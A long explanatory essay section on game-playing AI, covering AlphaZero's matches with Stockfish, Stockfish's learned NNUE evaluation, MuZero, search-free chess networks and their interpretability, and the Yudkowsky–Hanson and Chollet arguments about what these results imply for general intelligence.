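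*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess, in which captured pieces can return to the board). The team removed whatever was specific to Go. AlphaZero predicts the expected result, because chess has draws, and doesn't use rotated or reflected boards. It always plays with the latest weights instead of first testing new networks against old ones. The team trained a separate network for each game, using the same settings except for the amount of randomness in the choice of moves.

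In chess, AlphaZero overtook the program Stockfish, winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, after four hours of training. It then beat Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces, and drawing the other 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. In 1,200 further games against Stockfish, which began from the 12 openings most popular with human players, AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24. It also beat Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, by 90 wins to 8.

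Many chess players thought the match unfair. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from leading grandmasters and printed a full reply from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad made four complaints:

- Each program had one minute for every move. Stockfish's developers had put much work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed time per move made that useless.
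- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran on far more parallel threads (64) than its developers had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already analysed, was much too small for that many threads, at one gigabyte.

Romstad expected that more normal conditions would have produced many more draws. Collados, a critic quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), also found the fixed minute per move odd, since in most competitions players have a set time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware and compared Stockfish's computer to his laptop. He exaggerated, but AlphaZero did run on special chips that nobody could buy. Romstad also called "four hours of learning" highly misleading because of the hardware. The preprint supports this, since 5,000 TPUs were generating games during those hours.

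Romstad had no doubt that AlphaZero could have played better with more work, and he was most excited that two very different kinds of program now played at a superhuman level. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that in most of the games AlphaZero won, Stockfish rated its own position as fine for about 20 moves and then collapsed quickly. If he was right, Stockfish was making worse inferences about those positions than AlphaZero, despite searching almost a thousand times as many positions.

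A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game rematch in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. This time each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It searched 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. The team answered other objections with matches against a January 2018 version of Stockfish, against one with a strong library of opening moves, and from the championship's starting positions. AlphaZero won them all. It also beat Stockfish when given a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. In its report on the paper, the chess site chess24 asked in a heading whether the controversy was over.

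Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games in the first match to 84% in the rematch. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57% in the rematch, or about 50 points. The first match therefore probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but AlphaZero was still ahead in the rematch.

The hardware that AlphaZero and Stockfish used is hard to compare fairly. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero's network would run slowly on ordinary processors, so each program played on the kind of machine that suited it. AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did more than a thousandth of the computing, because a single evaluation by a large network takes far more arithmetic than one by Stockfish's formula.

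DeepMind also ran both matches itself and never released the program. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, provided an outside check when it entered the TCEC. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the scores. In the final of Season 14, which ended in February 2019, Stockfish beat Leela by 10 wins to 9, with 81 draws. Leela won Seasons 15 and 17, and Stockfish won Season 18 in mid-2020, by 23 wins to 16. Through Season 18, Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation. The results suggest that learned and hand-designed chess programs were close to equal in those years, which is enough to refute the claim that learned methods must do worse.

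### Stockfish adopts a learned evaluation

On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the program, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. The older evaluation scored a position with a formula that experts had written and tuned using chess concepts. The new one, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), computes the score from simple inputs. The developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate immediately the score that a search would reach by looking several moves ahead. AlphaGo Zero's training uses a similar idea.

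A chess move changes only a piece or two, so NNUE recalculates only the affected parts of its network. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside an alpha-beta search. Shogi programmers developed the method, and Stockfish's developers adapted it.

Comparing Stockfish with and without the network was a cleaner experiment than any match against AlphaZero, because both versions had the same search and ran on the same hardware. Over 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. A second test, of 40,000 games with more time and eight threads, showed a gain of 89 points. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined only half as many positions a second, so the learned evaluation more than made up for the lost speed.

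Stockfish's developers made NNUE the default in the next release, version 12, which typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. They kept the hand-written evaluation alongside the network for several years, then removed it in version 16.1 in 2024.

By 2026 the strongest chess program was Stockfish, whose evaluation is entirely learned, much of it from Leela, a program that still follows AlphaZero's approach. Stockfish won the TCEC final that ended in April, beating a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41 for its twelfth title in a row. Leela came third in the league stage that decides the finalists, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

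People still design the rest of Stockfish. Its alpha-beta search contains many refinements that programmers wrote and tested, and on the fastest hardware it examines over 500 million positions a second. The developers also choose what the network receives as input. They added information about which pieces are under threat in Stockfish 18, from January 2026, and about pairs of pawns in version 19. On the evidence from chess, the hand-design claim is wrong about judging positions, because the network beat the experts' formula so clearly that Stockfish's developers deleted the formula. For search, specialist engineering remains ahead of AlphaZero's general method. But Stockfish and Leela use different hardware and networks of very different sizes, so their tournament results don't show how much of Stockfish's lead comes from its search.

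### MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game during its search. It used them to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise when a game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a learned model. Their system, MuZero, has three functions, each of them a neural network:

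- The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

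To consider a knight move in chess, MuZero computes s⁰ from the board, applies g to s⁰ and the move to get s¹, and applies f to s¹ to estimate how promising the result is and which replies are likely. To examine a reply, it applies g again to s¹ and that reply. Monte Carlo tree search decides which lines to explore, as in AlphaZero. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero never constructs the board after the knight move. The hidden state doesn't have to correspond to a chess position, and training doesn't require that the board can be reconstructed from it.

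In training, the program takes a stretch of a game that it has played and feeds the moves through g for five steps. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

l = Σ_k [ l^r(u, r^k) + l^v(z, v^k) + l^p(π, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖².

Here u is the reward received, z is the result, π is the set of probabilities from the search, and l^r, l^v and l^p each measure the error of one prediction. The sum runs over the starting position and the five steps after it. The formula is AlphaGo Zero's with an added term for rewards, which video games give during play. The hidden state therefore needs to keep only what helps to predict these three quantities.

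"Without the rules" needs some qualification. When MuZero plays a real move, the game itself still updates the board, tells the system which moves are legal in the current position, and announces the result. The system has to learn the rules only for its look-ahead. Its designers used some knowledge too. For chess they gave the network the last 100 positions, where AlphaZero had received eight, because it could not otherwise predict some draws. (A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which makes 100 positions.)

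When both programs ran 800 simulations a move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation for each position. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the learned model in longer searches. MuZero had trained on searches of about 0.1 seconds, and its prediction errors could have accumulated as it looked further ahead. In Go, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, at up to ten seconds a move. This is good evidence against the pattern-only claim, at least for positions in a game on which the system has trained, because MuZero works out the consequences of move sequences it has never encountered, using rules it inferred from play.

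The team then trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games. AlphaZero's method did not suit these games because it assumes two players and a single result at the end. Researchers express scores on these games as a percentage of a human tester's score. The earlier systems in the table, R2D2 and LASER, learn without a model of the game and do not plan. MuZero Reanalyze is a variant that needs less new experience because it searches its old games again with its latest network.

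| System | Median score | Mean score | Frames of play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER | 431% | not listed | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. Its scores far exceed the human scores, but it also had far more practice. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 20 billion frames amount to more than ten years of continuous play at each game, and even 200 million take about 39 days. No human tester had comparable practice, so the table does not show that MuZero draws better conclusions than a person would from the same amount of evidence.

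Planning during play helped less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly with more simulations, up to about 100 simulations per move, and then levelled off, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model. Planning mattered more during training. When they replaced MuZero's search-based training with R2D2's method in Ms. Pacman, keeping the network the same size, the system learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. MuZero learned to play well even with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight actions available.

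The dynamics function in the 2019 version of MuZero predicted a single outcome for each action, so it could not represent chance events such as dice rolls. MuZero was also not designed for games with hidden information, such as poker, in which a player must reason about cards that only the opponent can see.

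## 2017 to 2026: How much of the strength is learned

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero all combine learned neural networks with a tree search that programmers wrote. A supporter of the pattern-only claim can therefore reply that the networks only recognise patterns and the search works out the consequences. Researchers have tested this reply by making the networks play without search and by examining what the networks compute before they choose a move.

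### What Marcus counts as built in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, raises a related objection to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which he treats as one line of systems. His target is the statement by Silver and colleagues that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. He writes thinking as a function of four things,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

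where a stands for the algorithms a system starts with, r for its ways of representing information, k for the knowledge it starts with, and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, a would be close to zero, and everything else would come from e.

Marcus finds AlphaGo Zero far from blank. Its programmers supplied:

- the rules of Go and the layout of the board;
- Monte Carlo tree search, which the system did not have to learn;
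- convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors at every point of the board, so that a shape learned in one corner also counts in another;
- a procedure for showing the network rotated and reflected boards, which they left out for chess because chess lacks that symmetry.

He adds that the team knew Go well. Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors, and ten of them had worked on the first AlphaGo.

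Silver and colleagues had left tree search off their list of built-in knowledge because the list covered only what someone would have to replace to teach the system another game. The disagreement is largely about whether a general method for solving games counts as built-in knowledge. The answer matters little for the claim about hand design, since tree search contains no advice on which Go moves are good. It matters more for the claim that the system only matches patterns, because tree search is the part that explicitly works out the consequences of moves.

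Marcus argues that the built-in structure was important by comparing AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had no rules or tree search and received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. He assumes, plausibly, that the Atari system could not have reached a top level in Go. He also suspects that DeepMind tried it and did not report the failure, but this is a guess. He concludes that AlphaGo illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He does not belittle the results, and he calls the systems hybrids of deep learning and older symbolic methods, close to the design he had been recommending. He concedes that his other claim, that AI in general would gain from more built-in structure, is weaker because nobody had tested it systematically.

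Later programs did without some of the items on Marcus's list. MuZero learned the rules it used for looking ahead. Marcus also wrote that he would be astonished if a Go program did as well without convolution, or something that did similar work, after a comparable amount of training. In chess, Leela's developers have since replaced convolution with a transformer, the network design behind language models, in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change added over 100 Elo points to the full program, compared with a convolutional network of about the same size.

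The new network has its own chess-specific structure, however. Its designers added a component that adapts the connections between squares to how pieces move and to the current position. In a small test network, this component added 83 Elo points compared with a standard way of encoding the squares. Convolution could be replaced, but this result supports Marcus's broader point that a design fitted to the problem helps a network learn.

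### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo Zero depends on search by entering its raw network as a separate player in their tournament. The raw network played the move it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
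| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network is rated 89 points below the version that beat Fan Hui. By the Elo formula, its expected score against that version is 1/(1 + 10^(89/400)) = 1/2.67, or about 37%. The older program searched with 176 graphics processors, while the raw network evaluates each position once. On these figures, what the network had learned made it nearly as strong as the whole 2015 program. It is also 147 points above Fan Hui, whose rating of 2908 anchored the 2016 scale, so it would score about 70% against him. But the two never played, so that estimate relies on a chain of games between programs.

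The raw network rates 2,130 Elo points below its own full system, so its expected score against that system is 1/(1 + 10^(2130/400)), or about 1 in 200,000. Search therefore adds an enormous amount of strength. Dividing 2,130 by the full system's rating of 5,185 does not give search's share of that strength, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary and the contributions are not additive. In the 2016 tournament, search with rollouts and no deep network rated only 1,457. The networks and other improvements in the full system are worth over 3,700 points more than that. Search gains little from looking further if it looks at the wrong moves or misjudges the positions it reaches.

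The figure of 1 in 200,000 should also not be taken literally, because Elo ratings measure large gaps poorly. A player 800 points stronger than an opponent would win 100 games in a row more than a third of the time, and a player 1,600 points stronger would do so 99% of the time, so a 100–0 score fits either gap. The ratings of very unequal players depend on the results of players in between, and any errors in those results accumulate. The ratings also depend on the Elo formula holding for gaps too large to check with real games. It is safer to read the figure as "practically never". The 37% is more trustworthy because the two players are close in strength.

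The raw network's training targets came from searches, so its weights contain some of what those searches found.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to evaluate chess moves as a search program does, but without searching. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, was first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 8,864 days to compute one after another. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

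In fast games on Lichess, the program earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The program also relied on Stockfish to choose among its five best moves when they all seemed almost certain to win, because otherwise it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

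Memorisation does not explain the results. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. In the researchers' tournament it rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, rated 2711, so it would score about 9% against Stockfish at those settings. Every training label came from a search, so the experiment is evidence that a network can predict the result of a search on a position it has never seen, but not that a system could reach this level without any search in its training.

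The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Without search, either the policy network plays its most probable move or the value network compares the positions after each legal move.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

As in Go, each chess program is much stronger with search, but a newer network without search comes close to an older one with it. Leela's policy network alone would score about 26% against AlphaZero with search.

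Networks without search have improved since. In a tournament on the same scale, Monroe and colleagues rated Leela's transformer at 2374 when it played its most probable move, and at 2466 when it compared the positions after every legal move. The first method used about a fiftieth of the arithmetic of Ruoss's network. The transformer was again trained on games played with search, at 600 positions a move. In October, *CHSM8* (2026) compared several recent models that play without search, and the strongest rated between 2230 and 2580 against Stockfish.

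Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that researchers had trained all the leading networks of this kind to imitate a stronger, slower teacher. They took Leela's transformer and trained it further on games it played against itself, with no search at any stage. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, give or take about 8, though the gain may be somewhat inflated because the team picked the best of many settings. A version trained further on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of them instead of 93.9%, but lost about 260 points in playing strength. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for playing strength when judging the quality of a chess program's inferences.

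They also avoid the word "grandmaster". No one has tested these networks in games with long time limits, and the only evidence from games against people comes from fast online play and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

The network did worse on puzzles with longer forced checkmates, which fits the pattern-only claim better. Before the extra training, it solved 99.9% of positions with a mate in one move, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. A network without search does the same amount of calculation for every position, however complicated, whereas a search can keep going. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one self-taught program rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times a move. The last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points, so search has diminishing returns.

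### What the networks compute

Even a strong raw network might rely on a huge collection of patterns. To investigate, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts something from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. If a simple probe can predict king safety from the activations, the network represents something like king safety. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used this method to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, although it had never received a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Probes began to detect these concepts at around the same stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

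In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's policy network uses information about future moves. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered position, for example with a piece added or removed, that changed the network's choice of move a lot but the weaker version's very little. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. If the probability of the right move fell, that square held information the network needed.

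The square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the probability of the right move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For squares not directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the largest reduction was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of this later move to the square of the first one. Switching off that connection, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the probability from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the player's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

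These tests are strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, since two of them changed its internal calculation and altered its choice. They used hard puzzles that the network had solved, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does compare them, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

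The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at some middle layer gave the right move but the full calculation did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar selection rules. Jenner's tests gave much the same results on these failures, so the look-ahead was still working. The later layers had shifted towards safe, quiet moves and away from sacrifices. When the researchers pushed the network's activations against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. They concluded that a preference learned in training had overridden a correct calculation.

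*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines one such mistake in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to calculations that gave too much weight to defending a pawn on g2. Searching one move ahead would have found the mate.

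### What human players have learned from the programs

A program could be strong because it calculates quickly or because it has better knowledge of the game. People cannot search tens of thousands of positions a second, so if they improve by studying the programs' moves, some of the programs' strength probably comes from knowledge that people can use.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero. They compared the line of play that its search preferred with lines it rejected, and treated each direction in the network's activations that separated them as a possible concept. To check that a concept was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on positions it had not seen. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed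 27.1% of the rest because they described AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four improved. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The study was small and compared the same players before and after, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to this kind of position. It scored them on finding AlphaZero's moves and did not test whether they later won more games.

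The evidence from Go covers far more players but is less direct, since memorised moves could explain some of the improvement. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues found that professionals made better decisions after AlphaGo's victory, and that moves nobody had played before became more common and tended to be better. Professionals seem to have explored more moves outside those that tradition recommended.

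### The pattern-only claim after these tests

The truth of the pattern-only claim differs between a complete program and its raw network. The claim is false of the complete program, because AlphaZero with search works out the consequences of moves in positions it has never met, and does so better than any person. The quality of those inferences does not depend on which part deserves the credit. Marcus could accept this and keep his view, because he attributes the success to the combination of networks and search. But the search does not do all the inferring, since search without the networks played far worse than the raw network does.

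The claim that the raw network cannot work out consequences in new cases is too strong. Leela's network learned to look ahead in some positions, though nobody programmed look-ahead into its layers. Marcus thought that people probably learn this kind of analysis, whereas programmers had to build it into AlphaZero. Leela's network is at least a partial exception, although its training examples came from a search that programmers wrote.

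A weaker claim, that networks without search work out consequences unreliably, has good support. The longer mates and the abandoned solutions are two examples. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports another, in which Ruoss's network falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, so a player who could fully work out the consequences of each move would lose only the benefit of familiar openings and positions. The size of the drop suggests that much of the network's skill depends on positions like those it was trained on, which is close to what Marcus predicted.

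## 2016 to 2021: Early arguments over games and general intelligence

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Several writers then asked what this implied for general intelligence, the ability to do well across many tasks, including new ones, without retraining for each. None thought AlphaGo had it, but they disagreed about whether its success was evidence of how hard general intelligence would be to build and how suddenly it might arrive.

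### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how AI would develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his definition of this scenario, which he called "FOOM".

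Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, in October 2017, that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the debate with Hanson, even though it had not redesigned itself. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson had doubted that a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered as much as the knowledge people had built up in each field and the specialised components that many companies would develop and sell to one another. If so, no single laboratory could get far ahead, because it would depend on everyone else's knowledge and components.

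Yudkowsky thought Go showed the opposite. People had worked out its opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and experts taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and within three days was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky concluded that this accumulated human skill was far below the best possible. He had said in the debate, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." He also concluded that a very strong system need not be complicated, since AlphaGo Zero had one network instead of AlphaGo's two and no hand-written inputs.

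Yudkowsky also took the speed of progress in Go as a sign that sudden progress was possible even before AI began improving itself. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being so strong that further matches were pointless. People had achieved this by simplifying and improving the design, without any AI improving itself.

One objection is that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. Yudkowsky answered that people had the same closed world and still needed centuries to learn to play well. A critic could reply that real tasks depend on facts about the world that are hard to learn, however fast a system thinks. Yudkowsky wanted opponents to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, since he believed that being wrong about it would be catastrophic.

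The conclusion about human skill is well supported for Go but weaker for fields where experience is harder to get. A Go program can test an idea by playing thousands of games on a computer, while a drug company has to wait to see what happens to its patients. Yudkowsky also overstated AlphaGo Zero's simplicity when he described it as built entirely out of neural nets, because it kept a tree search that programmers had written. DeepMind's lead in chess did not last long. By February 2019, fourteen months after AlphaZero's first paper, Leela Chess Zero, a program built by volunteers, was almost level with Stockfish.

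### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the debate had been about breadth. He agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy.

He then described AlphaGo Zero as one of many simple tools that do one kind of thing better than people. Computers have long sorted lists faster than anyone, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, predicts better than people do in many cases. Neither tool brought general intelligence close. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but saw no reason to think it was the last one anyone would need.

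In Hanson's experience of software, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into managing the complications. He therefore thought the design of any one tool mattered less in a broad system than in a narrow one. In his view, the best evidence would be how complicated broad systems turn out to be. The human brain is arguably one such system, and broad AI systems would be others once they existed. He did not expect any number of simple tools to be enough on their own, but he conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

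Hanson's reply gives too little weight to how AlphaGo Zero improved on the first AlphaGo. The first version was more complicated and had more human knowledge built in, and removing the complications made it stronger. That is some evidence that detail which looks necessary may not be, but it comes from one game, and Hanson was right that a broad system would be a better test. He also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, an estimate that the general-purpose models of the 2020s have made very hard to defend.

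### How far one result should move a belief

A result favours one view over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds. If A and B are rival views and E is the result, then

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|B)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Let A be the view that a few simple, general methods will be enough for broad intelligence, and B the view that it needs a great many specialised parts. The evidence, E, is a simple program that teaches itself Go in three days and plays better than any person.

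These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 30% beforehand, so the odds are 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. They think E had a 3% chance of happening by 2017 if A is true and a 2% chance if B is true. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the new odds are about 0.64 and the probability of A rises to 39%. This person would have been very surprised by E under either view, but their probability of A rises by only nine percentage points, because the change depends on the ratio of the two chances and not on how small they are.

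Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about this ratio. On the position Yudkowsky remembered, a field's accumulated knowledge protects it from newcomers, so E should have been very unlikely. If its chance under B were 0.25% instead of 2%, the ratio would be 12 and the probability of A would rise to about 84%. On the position Hanson described in his reply, simple tools often beat people at single tasks, so a ratio near 1 is reasonable. But he described this position after the result was known, when anyone can widen a view to fit what happened. The result was also unlikely on Yudkowsky's own view. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

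AlphaZero and MuZero add less evidence, because the four results are far from independent. Once AlphaGo Zero had worked, people on both sides could expect a similar method to work for chess. Treating the four results as independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the invented 30% to about 68%, which is too high.

### A general method and a general system

Yudkowsky was arguing about how general the method was, and Hanson about how much one system could do. A general method can produce narrow systems, as AlphaZero did. Its learning algorithm is general, at least among board games, since nearly the same settings produced superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go. But each trained player has its own network and could not play the other games, because the network's inputs and outputs fit only its own game. The chess network takes in 64 squares and gives probabilities for 4,672 encoded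 moves, while the Go network takes in 361 points and gives probabilities for 362 moves, one for each point and one for passing.

Someone could put the three networks into one program with a switch that selects the right one. The program would play three games, but it could not play a fourth without training again from random weights. A chess player also has to learn shogi, but already knows about forks, sacrifices and thinking a few moves ahead.

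The philosopher Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable", unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess. This is true of AlphaZero's method. Lyre also considers AlphaZero a long way from general intelligence, because someone has to specify the target that it learns to reach. The rules of Go supply a target by defining a win. No rulebook defines what counts as running a school well, so someone would have to specify that before a system could learn to do it.

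The separate networks rule out the popular inference that a machine able to beat the world's best Go player must be clever in other ways. People often make the same inference about one another and are often right, because a person who excels at Go has also learned other skills, such as reading and cooking. The separate networks do not refute Yudkowsky's argument, since he was not claiming that the trained program was general.

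### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, stated this problem more precisely in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. He argues that developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into a program, as the Deep Blue team did, or by giving it almost unlimited practice. In both cases, a high score on one task tells us little about how the system would do on a task nobody had prepared it for. He concludes that a measure of intelligence should account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the test is from that experience.

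AlphaGo Zero does badly by this measure. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, or one forty-fifth as many. The gap is even larger if simulations are counted. The program ran 1,600 before each move, so with about 150 moves in a game it examined more than a trillion positions. Its skill was superhuman, but professionals reach a very high level with a tiny fraction of that experience.

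Yudkowsky's comparison with centuries of human play supports the opposite conclusion, because it treats all of humanity as the learner. People have almost certainly played far more than 4.9 million games of Go, and no one reached AlphaGo Zero's level. By that count, the program made better use of its games than humanity did. But Chollet's measure applies to a single system, so a fair comparison with an individual player should count the lessons inherited from earlier players as prior knowledge. It should also count what people bring from evolution and childhood, which is very hard to quantify.

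None of this lowers the quality of AlphaGo Zero's inferences about Go, because a winning move is just as good if it took five million games to learn.

### Fair matches between people and machines

Experience is only one way a match can be lopsided. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven, drawn from public arguments about programs for backgammon, chess, Go and video games. They are applied below to AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

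| Kind of fairness | What it asks | AlphaGo against Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information? | Yes; both had the whole board |
| Output | Can both act in the same ways and at the same speed? | Yes in effect; a person placed AlphaGo's stones |
| Experience | Have both practised for a similar amount of time? | No; AlphaGo had played millions of games |
| Knowledge | Could both use what others had written down or recorded? | No; AlphaGo had learned from many human games, and Lee had only a few of AlphaGo's to study |
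| Compute | Do both have similar computing power? | No common measure exists |
| Psychological | Can fatigue and fear affect both? | No; only Lee could tire or feel pressure |
| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the wider world? | No, but it hardly matters in Go |

Input and output matter much more in video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches when it could see all the visible parts of the map at once. Its developers then made it move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. The earlier wins were clearly not on equal terms, but one loss isn't enough to establish that the camera was the reason.

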